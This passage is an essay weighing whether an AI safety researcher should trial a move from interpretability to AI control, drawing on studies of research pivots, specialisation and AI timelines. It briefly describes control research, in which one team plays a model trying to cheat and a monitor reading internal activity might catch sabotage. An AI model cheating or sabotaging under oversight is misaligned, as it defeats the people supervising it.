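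Malamud used administrative records from British universities and a postal survey of about 8,000 graduates, focusing on those who finished in 1980. He sorted subjects and occupations into 12 broad categories and counted a switch when a graduate's job and degree fell into different ones. About 42% of the Scottish graduates switched, and his preferred estimate put the English rate about 6 percentage points higher. That estimate was based on where students had lived before university, because those who crossed the border to study may have been unusual.

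He also checked whether the English and the Scots differ in temperament or job market. He found no difference between England and Wales, where students specialise equally early, or between English and Scottish people with graduate degrees, which are specialised in both countries. Scottish students were more willing to change course at university, with 18% doing so compared with 7% in England. The gap in unrelated jobs was still there six years after graduation.

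This is good evidence that people learn about their fit by sampling, and that what they learn is valuable enough to make some of them give up years of training. But most of the switches were much bigger than Ruth's. A move from interpretability to control wouldn't count as a switch in Malamud's 12 categories, or even in his finer set of 42. The closest parallel is his result for engineers. The Scots were also generally less likely to switch between branches of engineering, as when a mechanical engineer takes an electrical engineering job.

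A companion paper on wages, *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010), found no significant difference between the two countries in graduates' average pay or reported satisfaction. Having less time to build skills may have offset what the Scots gained from choosing better.

A more recent study favours breadth, though perhaps for a different reason. In 2007 the National University of Singapore unexpectedly required honours students in arts and social sciences to take more courses in their main subject, which reduced the breadth of their studies by around 10%. In *Depth or Diversity*, Seah, Pan and Tan (2025) compared these students with earlier students and with students in four other faculties. The affected students earned 1.9% less two years after graduation, which could easily have been chance, and 4.8% less after six years, a result significant only at the 10% level. Seah and colleagues suspect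 that employers rewarded the broader students for having more varied skills. They found little sign that those students had changed jobs more readily, as people still looking for a match might.

The experiment in *From Theory to Practice* is closer to Ruth's offer. Researchers randomly assigned 1,787 engineering students to start six-month work terms in either their second or third year. Students who went earlier chose different electives and majors, and differed in how likely they were to be in engineering years later. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that six months of real work changes people's choices, but weaker evidence that it improves them. Early exposure did noticeably improve lower-income students' academic and professional results.

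Theory doesn't settle how widely a person should sample, either. *Incentives to Discover Talent* presents an economic model in which trying different types of work is efficient whatever a person first learns about herself, as long as her possible talents follow the same bell curve in every field. She may do better to concentrate on one type of work and learn how good she is at it if the distributions are lopsided, if they differ between fields, or if she builds skills as she goes. All three probably apply to AI safety research. Ruth builds skills in interpretability every month, and the rewards for research are lopsided.

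### A ladder of tests

A trial need not begin with a six-month placement. 80,000 Hours recommends a ladder of tests, with a pause after each one to reconsider. For someone looking at a new agenda, it might go like this:

1. Read about the area and what the jobs in it involve (2 to 5 hours).
2. Talk to people who work in it, starting with one and adding three more if it still looks promising, and read a book or two (2 to 20 hours).
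3. Do a short project, such as replicating a paper, or apply for jobs in the area (1 to 4 weeks).
4. Take an internship, a placement or a graduate degree (2 to 24 months).

People often test their fit for a field with a bigger commitment than they need. 80,000 Hours regularly meets people who apply for a master's degree to try out economics, when they could have read a textbook first.

A simple calculation shows why to start with short tests. Lynette, a career coach who has collected accounts of how people tested their options, quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's method for planning projects, which is to do the parts that give the most information per unit of time first. When any step could make the whole plan fail, that means starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure for the time it takes. If a two-hour conversation has a 10% chance of putting Ruth off control, it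 scores 0.05 per hour. A 160-hour project with a 50% chance scores about 0.003. She should have the conversation first, even though she would learn far more from the project.

When Kit Harris reconsidered his career, he listed 50 roles, ranked them roughly, and looked more closely at the top ten. He eventually worked on contract for an organisation that advises donors, and then took a permanent job there.

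Lynette once tested whether journalism suited her by trying to draft a blog post every day for a week, because she had read that journalists need to write quickly. She couldn't do it, but she learned little from this because blogging and journalism are different kinds of writing. She later thought she should have taken the headline of a short published article, written the piece herself in a day, and compared the two. An aspiring control researcher could do something similar by reading only the question a published paper addresses, spending a week designing and running an experiment, and then reading the rest of the paper to compare approaches.

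A 2022 guide to trying alignment research suggests another short test, which is to spend six hours on the open theoretical problem of how to get an AI system to report what it actually knows. If those are among the worst six hours of the reader's week, the career may not be for them. This is a sensible test of whether someone enjoys theory, but a person who hated it might still be very happy running experiments on language models, so a bad result doesn't rule out the whole field.

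### What a fellowship measures

If a fellow's twelve-week interpretability project goes well, she may have a talent for the area. But her mentor may have given her a question that was almost certain to produce a result, or the effect she was looking for may have happened to be large. She may also just write code quickly, which would help her in any empirical agenda and so gives her no reason to prefer interpretability.

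Malamud's model is a useful way to think about this. Each course a student takes gives a signal, made up of how well the subject really suits the student plus some noise, and one of his examples of noise is the quality of the teaching. After n signals, the student should move this fraction of the way from their original belief to what they have observed:

n / (n + r)

In his simulations, Malamud assumed that the noise in what a course shows about a student's fit has four times the variance of fit itself. With that illustrative value, a single course should move a student's opinion of their fit only a fifth of the way toward what the course suggests.

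A fellowship is harder to interpret than a series of courses because all of a fellow's projects usually share one mentor. If fit, the mentor's contribution and luck with the project all vary equally, then after one project a fellow should move her estimate of her fit a third of the way from her prior expectation towards her results. After three projects with the same mentor, she should move it three sevenths of the way. More projects with that mentor would never justify moving it more than half way, because she couldn't separate her own ability from the mentor's help. Two projects with different mentors would already justify moving it half way. The equal proportions are invented, but extra projects can't average out the effect of a shared mentor. A fellow who wants to know whether an area suits her may therefore learn more from a second mentor than from a long extension with the first, even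 if she would build more skill during the extension.

Ruth's original calculation assumed that a year in control would settle the question. Suppose instead that the year goes well 80% of the time if she is very good at control, and 30% of the time if she isn't. The chance of a good year is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, and a good year raises the chance that she is very good only from 0.2 to 0.4. She should still move after a good year, since she can expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.44 units a year in control, and go back to interpretability after a bad one. Her expected total is 9 × (0.4 × 1.44 + 0.6 × 1), or about 10.6 units. The trial still beats staying, but by 0.6 units instead of 2.6, and the advantage disappears if a poor fit has about a 44% chance of a good year. In practice she would keep learning after she moved and could return, which would recover some of the difference.

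Some abilities also show up much sooner than others. A programmer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, and an experimenter within days whether her result holds up. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches will be productive, is tested roughly once per project. In a twelve-week fellowship the mentor has often chosen the question, so the fellow's own taste may not be tested at all. Failure is also weak evidence of poor fit, since most alignment research fails, including whole research directions. And a few months is a small part of the time it takes to develop a skill. One experienced career adviser suspects that reaching a world-class level takes 30 to 80 good hours of work a week for at least five years, and often ten to twenty.

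One AI safety researcher has written about spending roughly a year and a half testing their fit. They were a PhD candidate in AI safety, did a MATS fellowship with an extension, briefly led an independent research group, and worked at one research organisation before joining another. They describe the process as a bit bumpy but extremely valuable. They learned that they burn out easily, need to set their own pace, and can't make themselves do work that doesn't interest them. They also found that they have far more ideas than they could carry out alone. They now aim for senior roles at small independent organisations, where they can start projects and hand them over.

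This is one person's account, and they are happy with how things turned out. Almost everything they learned was about the kind of role and workplace that suits them, rather than which research agenda they should pursue. Ruth could also learn a great deal in six months about whether she likes being a contributor on a small team, without necessarily changing agendas.

### Choosing by fit or by importance

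People who agree on the formula still disagree about which factor to consider first. One alignment researcher advises people to choose between ways of helping mainly by personal fit. He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one is much larger than the other differences in impact between most pairs of AI safety jobs. By fit he means both what a person is really good at and what they really enjoy, which is broader than the productivity ratio. To find it, he recommends doing concrete projects with fast feedback and noticing how quickly one makes progress.

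The best argument for this view is that Ruth could learn something about her fit for control within months, while even experts disagree about which agendas will work. Being good at something also builds career capital that she would keep even if the agenda failed.

A writer in the effective altruism movement argued in 2022 that careers differ so much in impact that people should start with the most important option on their list and move down only on good evidence, which amounts to the upside strategy. The writer put technical AI safety research at the top and estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time. They thought most capable people early in their careers who shared the writer's aims should try it for a few months.

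Students can misjudge their own fit by comparing themselves with the people around them. They notice that some know more about AI safety and conclude that their own strengths must lie elsewhere, when they may only lack vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks. If they trust that impression, they will rule out the most important options before testing them.

In May 2023 the writer withdrew the conclusion, though they still stood by much of the reasoning. They had come to see governance and policy work as more tractable and alignment research as less so, and now thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to governance, except those with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. The main weakness of starting with importance is that the ranking of options can change in less time than it takes to finish a PhD.

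The two positions cover different ranges of options, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 argument was about all possible careers, which plausibly differ in impact by a factor of ten or more. The advice to choose by fit was for people who already accepted that working on AI safety would have the most impact, and its author also listed the research directions he found most promising and others he considered overrated. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends first identifying some high-impact paths, then choosing between them largely by fit. In its example, if the top 30% of people in a field produce twice as much as the average, someone who expects to be in the top 30% of one field and average in another might prefer the first even if the second has up to twice the average impact. Ruth thinks both of her agendas are worthwhile, so fit should count for a lot, but it should count for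 less if she comes to believe that one is ten times as valuable as the other.

In a 2026 essay, a first-year university student questioned the idea of fit, arguing that if people can learn almost anything, advice to find what they are naturally good at is sometimes wrong. The student doubted that they were maximally gifted at mathematics, but thought they could learn a good amount of it, or of policy analysis or machine learning engineering, if they tried hard. They admitted that this leaves too many options, and used their beliefs about AI timelines to narrow them down.

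This is partly right, particularly for beginners. 80,000 Hours also says that people build their abilities more than they discover them, and that "What could I become good at?" is a better question than "What am I good at?". If Ruth could become equally good at control and interpretability with practice, she would not need a trial and should choose the more important area. But learning a lot of mathematics is different from doing outstanding research, which has most of the impact. A 2014 meta-analysis found that deliberate practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as chess, music and sport, and only 1% in the professions. Other researchers dispute the exact figures, and practice is hard to measure in a profession, but it would be surprising if effort accounted for most of the gap between good researchers and the best ones.

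A reader who works with highly analytical people objected to the essay on different grounds. They said that everyone they had known who did memorable work had felt drawn to their field, and even to their speciality within it, and that nobody keeps up years of effort for strategic reasons alone. If that is right, a trial may be more useful than its noisy results suggest. After six months working on AI control, Ruth might still not know whether she was brilliant at it, but she would probably know whether she wanted to carry on.

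## The cost of changing research area and what scientists' careers show

Ruth's calculation so far assumes that if she takes the placement and control suits her badly, she can return to interpretability immediately and work as well as before. Few researchers manage that. Changing area sets researchers back, and returning usually does too, which weakens the case for a trial.

### What Ruth would lose

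When a researcher changes area, the most visible loss is the work she doesn't do while she learns. In her first weeks, Ruth would read papers her new colleagues read two years ago and set up software they already have running. This loss ends once she has caught up, and her calculations already include it, because she assumed that a year's trial would produce nothing.

Her knowledge of interpretability tools would also be less useful in control, and part of it would be out of date if she went back after a year.

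Her reputation and contacts are also in interpretability, where people who use her paper send her their questions and drafts. If she moved to control, she would have to earn that attention again, and somebody else in interpretability would gradually get it.

Finally, doors can close, and not only in academia. A small nonprofit that fills a post may not have another for years.

Suppose that a failed trial costs Ruth half a year of interpretability work while she catches up. Trials fail four times out of five in her example, so this takes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units off the average. Over a horizon of T years, staying gives T units and the one-year trial used to give 1.4 × (T − 1), so the trial paid if she had more than 3.5 years ahead of her. Now it gives 1.4 × (T − 1) − 0.4, and she needs more than 4.5 years. For a trial of L years and a catching-up period of c years, the condition is

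T > 3.5L + 2c

so every month of catching up adds two months to the horizon she needs. With ten years ahead of her this hardly matters, since the trial still gives 12.2 units against 10 for staying. With four years ahead of her, it changes the answer.

If Ruth instead came back permanently 5% less productive, the trial would still give about 12.2 units over ten years, the same as with the half-year of catching up. Over thirty years, the permanent loss would reduce her output by nearly three times as much as the catching up would. Researchers should therefore worry mostly about temporary losses if they expect to have little time, and more about lasting ones the longer they expect to work.

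The largest loss from changing area could be the option to return. If Ruth's employer had not promised to keep her post open, she might have found no way back after a failed trial and had to carry on in control at 0.4 units a year. A 30% chance of that after a failed trial would cut the trial's expected gain by about 1.3 units, half of the original 2.6. The promise is worth more to her than any plausible saving in catching-up time, so she was right to ask for it before saying yes to anyone.

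### The pivot penalty

All of those figures are invented, but several groups have measured what happens to scientists who change research area. The largest study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), covers 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents.

Hill and colleagues measured how far each paper lay from its author's recent work by looking at its references. For each author they counted how often each journal appeared in the reference lists of the previous three years, and then did the same for the new paper. With more than 40,000 journals, each set of counts is a very long list of numbers, and the size of the pivot is

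pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. It is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if it cites none of them. Suppose a chemist has always split her references equally between two journals. If her next paper splits them equally between one of those journals and a journal new to her, the similarity and the pivot are both 0.5. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged across the team.

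A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its field and year. If pivoting made no difference, 5% of papers would be hits whatever the size of the pivot. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Other ways of scoring papers also show lower scores for larger pivots. On average, papers with the smallest pivots are in the 58th percentile of citations for their field and year, and those with the largest are in the 36th.

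Those hit rates include only published work, so they understate the penalty for a large pivot. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that journals eventually published virtually all of those with the smallest pivots, but only two thirds of those with the largest.

Papers with large pivots tend to combine sources that rarely appear together, which makes them more original in one sense. But earlier research found that the most successful papers are mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations added, and papers with large pivots tend to lack the conventional part. This explains only part of the penalty, which remained substantial when Hill and colleagues allowed for both qualities. Still, it suggests that Ruth would probably do better to bring one interpretability technique to an ordinary control problem than to reinvent the area.

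Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a summary of a Nature editorial, reports that the penalty held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and that it has grown over time.

### How much of the penalty is real?

People who write papers far from their usual work may differ from people who don't. They may be less established, or they may be statisticians who briefly helped with someone else's project, since the data include every listed author. The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% therefore mixes the effect of moving with differences between the people who move and those who don't, so it isn't a forecast of how Ruth's own work would change. Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers only with other papers by the same person, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent.

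Even then, a researcher may pivot because her old work was drying up. To get round this, Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had cited papers that were later retracted. A retraction gives these scientists a reason to change direction that has nothing to do with their own talent. The study covered 13,455 retractions, excluded anyone who had written a retracted paper, and compared scientists who had cited one with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Those who had relied on a retracted paper moved further from their earlier work, and their impact fell. This is much better evidence that pivoting itself lowers impact. It isn't perfect, because a scientist who has lost the foundation of her work might do worse for a while even if she didn't change direction. Ruth's case is also different, because the work she builds on hasn't been retracted.

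The Covid pandemic instead drew researchers towards a new problem. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 Covid papers from 2020, some by authors whose earlier work was close to the subject and some by authors with almost no connection to it. The pivot sizes in three of their examples are 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. Citations had not had time to build up, so they scored each paper by how often its journal had published hits in the past, and they found the pivot penalty again.

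Covid is probably the closest parallel to AI safety, a problem that many people consider urgent and that draws in physicists, philosophers and software engineers. During Covid, a researcher who wrote a middling paper on masks may have done more good than she would have done with an excellent one on plant enzymes. A move can lower the quality of a researcher's work and still raise its value, if the new problem matters enough more. Ruth's formula includes both the quality of the work and the importance of the problem, but the penalty is measured in citations, which bear only on quality.

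The obvious objection to the study is its use of citations. An outsider has few friends in the field to cite her, so some of the penalty may reflect her lack of contacts rather than the quality of her paper. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained an evaluation of an earlier version. In Kao and Reinstein (2025), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praises the data and the breadth of the result, but worries that the study underexplores the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raises the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far a scientist has pivoted.

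The published version addresses some of these criticisms. The penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations after two, five or ten years, so delayed recognition doesn't seem to explain it, at least within a decade. It also remains when they use 154 broad fields instead of journals. The evaluator still seems to be right about the benefits of pivoting.

The study also can't show whether Ruth would still be behind after five years, because it mostly shows how the first few papers in a new area do. Three years after she moved, control would be her recent work, and her new papers would count as small pivots. Hill and colleagues get a similar pattern using an author's entire past record, but new papers gradually become part of that record too.

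### Changing field before there is a reputation to lose

If the penalty came entirely from lost reputation and contacts, people with neither should not face it. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 PhD applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

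The average pivoter was 5.3% less likely to be admitted than applicants to the same programme in the same year with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds. This difference is real but small, amounting to 0.8 percentage points when the university admits 15% of applicants. An applicant would lose about as much by having undergraduate grades 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

The pivoters who got in took longer to finish. At any given time, a pivoter who was still enrolled was about 11% less likely to be graduating than a similar student who had stayed in the same subject, though that figure is very uncertain. Pivoters published about as much as those who stayed and received about as many citations. They also did no better at the very top, where one would hope to see a reward for taking a risk.

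A student who changes field early seems to lose mostly time. She has little reputation at stake, but she has to acquire new knowledge and overcome the doubts of the people who judge her. Those doubts may be the easiest part to fix. Applicants with no letter from anyone in the new field faced a clear penalty. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with such a letter, although this difference was statistically significant only on the two alternative measures of distance and could have been chance on the main one. For Ruth, the equivalent would be working for a few months with one respected person in AI control who will later vouch for her.

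### Switching often and switching far

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) examines whole careers instead of single papers. It covers 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. For each physicist, Zeng and colleagues drew a network linking any two papers that shared a reference, and treated the clusters as topics. Most physicists had only three or four topics. A physicist "switches" when two consecutive papers belong to different topics.

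The most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average during about their first twelve years, and more than average later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people who switch often don't look like leaders in any one subject, and so attract fewer citations.

This finding is mostly about working on several topics at once, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the advice to explore young and settle later is backwards. A physicist who studies lasers for ten years and then superconductors for ten years switches once, while one who alternates between them for twenty years switches with every paper. A scientist can therefore have a low rate of switching and still have changed topic completely. The 50-paper minimum also leaves only about 1.4% of the physicists in the database, and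 excludes anyone whose career ended before reaching 50 papers because a change of topic went badly.

Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, try to explain why some studies find that switching helps and others find that it hurts. They measure how often a scientist's papers touch an area missing from her previous five papers, and the average distance between each paper and those five. Moving from statistics to machine learning and moving from acoustics to lasers both count as switches, but the second covers a much greater distance.

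They also found that scientists who have already done well tend to stay in the same research area, which makes staying look like the cause of their success. In the data, frequent switching no longer appears harmful once they account for earlier success.

Scientists who switched topics often, but to closely related ones, later received up to 19% more citations per paper than others. Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers". The pattern is rare, and it holds in physics, chemistry and biomedicine. Scientists who made a drastic change to this style also gained citations, which makes it more plausible that a person could adopt it on purpose. But nobody knows why they changed, and something else, such as a better job with wider-ranging colleagues, might have caused both the change and the extra citations.

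### Exploring and then concentrating

The evidence closest to the usual career advice comes from *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021). The study examined what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists were doing just before and during a hot streak, a period in which someone produces several of their best works close together.

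For scientists, they sorted papers into topics with the network method that Zeng and colleagues had developed, and measured how spread out a person's work was:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i and n is the number of papers. Ten papers on one topic give 0, ten papers on ten topics give 1, and five papers on each of two topics give 0.3. The baseline places the start of each person's hot streak at a random point in the same career.

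People's work was more varied than the baseline before a hot streak and more concentrated during it. For scientists, the chance of a hot streak starting was 19.2% higher when a period of exploring was followed by a period of concentrating, and the figures for artists and directors were similar. Exploring without concentrating afterwards, or concentrating without exploring first, went with a lower chance than the baseline.

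Scientists tended to explore in small teams and concentrate in larger ones. The topic they eventually settled on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular one they had tried, so they seem to have been somewhat selective.

The 19.2% increase in probability is modest. It describes the timing of success within a career and doesn't compare explorers with people who never explored. The method also detects exploration only through published papers. If Ruth tried control for six months, disliked it and wrote nothing, she would look in Liu and colleagues' data like someone who had been concentrating all along.

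*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the very best people in science, music, chess and sport started out, drawing on 19 datasets and 34,839 people. According to Silicon Canals' summary, outstanding young performers tended to progress fast through intensive practice in one discipline. Adults who reached the highest international level had more often developed gradually, with experience in several disciplines before they narrowed down. *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way*, a press release from Güllich's university, RPTU, concludes that young people should get support in two or three disciplines, such as mathematics and a language.

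Silicon Canals cautions that this is a synthesis of existing studies, and that no experiment assigned children to specialise or to explore. Looking back from people who reached the top can also give the wrong impression of which start offers better odds. Suppose that 10,000 children start broadly and 100 of them become world-class, while 1,000 start narrowly and 50 do. Two thirds of the world-class adults started broadly, yet the narrow starters were five times as likely to become world-class. Whatever the real rates are, dividing a childhood between chess and the violin is very different from choosing between two kinds of machine learning research at 27.

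### Why the findings seem to conflict

Studies variously report that changing research area hurts scientists, helps them, and comes before their best work, but these findings conflict mostly because the studies compare different things. Hill and colleagues compare papers far from a researcher's previous work with papers close to it, which is the right evidence on how a researcher's first attempts will do after a long move. Zeng and colleagues compare people who keep several topics going with people who take one at a time. Yang and colleagues separate how often people move from how far they move, and find that short moves are associated with later success. Liu and colleagues compare different points in the same career, and their measure ignores distance, so the exploration they observed may have consisted largely of short moves.

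The evidence is consistent with scientists gaining from trying several neighbouring topics and then settling on one, and losing from moving to distant fields or never settling. This is inferred from several correlations, all in fields where people publish in journals and cite each other's work. The weakest assumption is that citations track something Ruth cares about. Still, this explanation fits the evidence better than "always specialise" or "always explore", and it suggests that the next thing for Ruth to find out is how far a new area would be from her current work.

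### How far is it from interpretability to control?

Nobody seems to have published a map of the distances between AI safety agendas, so this estimate is rough. Suppose half of the references in Ruth's papers are to preprints, 40% to machine learning conferences and 10% to neuroscience journals. Suppose a typical AI control paper has 60% preprints, 25% machine learning conferences and 15% computer security conferences. If each group counts as one journal, her pivot would be about 0.07, compared with 0.51 for the middling Covid example.

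A move to agent foundations would be a much larger pivot for Ruth than the move to control she is considering. If three quarters of the references in that field were split evenly between philosophy, mathematics and economics, and most of the rest were preprints, her pivot would be about 0.6. Most of the warnings in the research on pivoting apply to a move of that size and hardly at all to the move to control. Xiang and colleagues would probably not record the latter as a move, since their scale treats a step from physics to astronomy as one of the larger ones.

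These scales are too coarse for a field that publishes nearly everything in the same few venues, because two papers can cite the same conferences and share no ideas. The estimate of 0.07 is therefore closer to a lower limit than to the true value. It would also be sensible to consider what Ruth would bring from her current work.

Quite a lot of what she knows would probably carry over to control. Besides her general skill with experiments, she knows how language models behave when fine-tuned. Some interpretability methods are also directly useful in control, because a monitor that reads a model's internal activity might catch sabotage that is invisible in its output. She lacks the adversarial way of thinking that control needs, in which one team plays a model that is trying to cheat and another tries to stop it. People from computer security already have that. She would also have to learn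 what counts as a convincing result in the new area, which nobody writes down.

Teams change direction as well, sometimes without leaving their agenda. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Its researchers had tried the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and simpler methods had worked better. They lost the use of some of their specialised knowledge of the tool, but they kept their jobs, colleagues and reputation, and most of their skills applied to their next work. A group that moves together avoids most of the losses Ruth would face by moving alone.

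Short moves like this also went with later success in Yang and colleagues' work. A researcher already working on one of the five mostly empirical agendas seems likely to lose fairly little by trying another. The evidence on long pivots deserves more weight for somebody considering a switch between agent foundations and any of the five.

### Do people stay too long?

So far the worry has been that Ruth will move when she shouldn't, but career advisers mostly worry about the opposite. 80,000 Hours expects people to stay on their current path too long because they dislike the short-term downsides of switching and the uncertainty of a new option, and because of sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it.

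People easily confuse sunk costs with switching costs. The two years Ruth has spent on interpretability are a sunk cost. They are gone whatever she does, so they shouldn't influence her decision. She still has the skills and contacts she gained, and losing the use of some of them by leaving would be a switching cost. She should count them only for the future work they would make possible. If she thinks it would be a shame to waste the fellowship, she is counting the sunk cost.

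The best-known evidence that people are too slow to change is Steven Levitt's coin-toss experiment, whose headline result was a 2.2-point gain in happiness. Levitt first offered the volunteers advice on making hard choices, so only those who were still undecided tossed the coin. He asked them two months and six months later whether they had made the change and how happy they were on a scale of 1 to 10.

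Because the coin toss was random, people who got "change" and people who got "stay" should be alike in every other respect, so any difference in their later happiness must come from the toss. Comparing people who changed with people who didn't would prove little, because people might be more likely to go through with a change that already looked good. Not everyone obeyed the coin, so the effect of a change is the difference in happiness between the two groups divided by the difference in how often they changed. If, say, a "change" result made people 25 percentage points more likely to change, and that group was on average 0.55 points happier, then each change it caused raised happiness by an average of 0.55 / 0.25 = 2.2 points.

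Someone who is undecided expects to be about equally happy either way. If people judged such choices without bias, those who got "change" would on average end up no happier than those who got "stay". The "change" group did end up happier, at least on the important decisions, so undecided people had been undervaluing change.

This estimate may apply only partly to a research career, because it covers decisions as varied as quitting a job and ending a relationship. Many of the volunteers were presumably leaving something that made them miserable, while Ruth likes her job. Six months is long enough to find out whether a person is happier, but many research projects take longer. A researcher could also be happier with a new agenda but produce less work that matters, particularly in the first few years, when the pivot penalty would apply.

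Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which scientists tended to avoid large pivots even when a funder offered substantial grants for a particular topic. These scientists may have been too cautious, or they may have been sensible, given what happens to papers from large pivots. It is hard to tell which from the outside. Nature's editorial, as Academica summarises it, argues that the scientific world should encourage and celebrate people who explore new fields, but that is up to funders and employers, and Ruth has to decide under the rewards that exist now.

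Levitt's result doesn't justify a rule that every undecided researcher should move, but the evidence does favour a short move with a guaranteed way back. Ruth would lose little by moving, her doubts about control are large, and people are known to be biased towards staying put. Some of her slight lean towards interpretability may come from that bias.

### What AI agents do to the cost of a trial

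AI agents that write code and run experiments can shorten several of the slow steps in a trial. Ruth would no longer need to spend her first fortnight learning another team's software, and she could try ten small variations of an experiment in the time one used to take.

Suppose that writing code and running experiments made up 60% of her one-year trial, and that agents do this part three times as fast. The trial shrinks to 0.6 years. If she still needed half a year to catch up after a failure, the horizon at which the trial pays would fall from 4.5 years to 3.1, and if agents also halved the catching-up time it would fall to 2.6. (The speed-up has to shorten the trial to matter. If agents simply doubled her output in both areas, each month away from interpretability would cost twice as much as before, each later year in control would bring in twice as much, and the balance wouldn't change.)

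The evidence on the size of these savings is indirect. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study in Nature by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, which covered 41 million papers. Researchers whose papers showed signs of AI use published more than three times as many articles as others, and their careers advanced faster. Some of that gap surely exists because energetic and well-funded people took up AI tools first. The study also counts finished articles, and a person can publish faster without learning any sooner whether an area suits her.

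Evans and colleagues also found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. If the same holds when people try out research areas, AI agents will make it much easier to try agendas with plenty of public code and standard tests, such as robustness, but will help much less with agent foundations. A newcomer who tries whatever is quickest to try would then explore the same crowded areas as everyone else.

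Agents can also make a trial less informative. Ruth's noisy one-year trial stopped being worthwhile once a person with a poor fit had about a 44% chance of a good year, and an agent that writes competent code for anybody will raise that chance. But a shorter trial can be worthwhile with more noise. At 0.6 years, ignoring any loss from returning, the limit rises to about 53%. Whether agents make trials more or less worthwhile therefore depends on whether the time they save outweighs the information lost.

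Ruth can reduce the blurring by judging herself on something other than code, which is weak evidence of a researcher's own talent once agents do most of the engineering. A better test is whether she picks questions worth asking, notices when an agent's result is wrong, and knows what to try next. The job will also need those abilities if agents keep improving. If agents improve enough to make these choices as well, her own work may matter for fewer years, which would shorten her horizon but not make the trial less useful. If she chooses the question herself and lets agents write the code, a two-month trial might tell her more about her research taste than a traditional six-month placement would.

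Agents don't help Ruth build a reputation or contacts, and they can't vouch for her to a control team, but they make it easier to run a trial without leaving her job. She could spend two weeks' holiday, or a month of evenings, on a small control experiment of her own design and have no catching up to do afterwards. With c at zero and L at a twenty-fifth of a year, even a very short horizon would justify the trial, provided she learned something from it. She would learn less than in six months with the team, but she could find out that she hates the work before anyone had rearranged a team around her arrival.

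## Short timelines and the length of the planning horizon

The one-year trial of AI control would gain Ruth 2.6 units if she had ten working years ahead of her. With T years, it adds

0.4 × (T − 1) − 1

units, because she gives up one unit during the trial and gains 0.4 in each later year. That is 0.6 over five years, but over three it is −0.2, and she would do better to stay in interpretability. If powerful AI arrives soon and ends the period in which her work matters, a trial that was an obvious bargain becomes a mistake, although nothing about Ruth or AI control has changed.

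### Time until what?

T is easy to confuse with the number of years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Benjamin Todd separates the two in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argues that people should ask which years will be their most impactful and treat the time until then as their horizon.

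For someone working on AI, Todd expects those to be the years just before and after AGI. If AI then transforms the world slowly, there may be useful things to do for 10 or 15 years after AGI. He therefore thinks that a three-year horizon is probably too short, even for people who expect AGI soon, and that everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. He cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who averaged over different timelines and concluded that someone marrying now can expect about ten years of marriage before the world becomes too strange to plan for.

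A researcher's work can also stay useful after she is no longer needed. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems that do alignment research. Without it, those systems would have to rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. If that is right, Ruth's half-finished work on control might matter even if she never finishes it. But somebody has to trust the systems with the work, and an agenda she has explored for only six months may not be worth handing over.

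The planning horizon can also be shorter than the time to AGI. If AI companies decide in the next two years how they will supervise their own systems, control research finished in the fifth year may have little effect, even if AGI is ten years away.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, is at the fast end. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work.)

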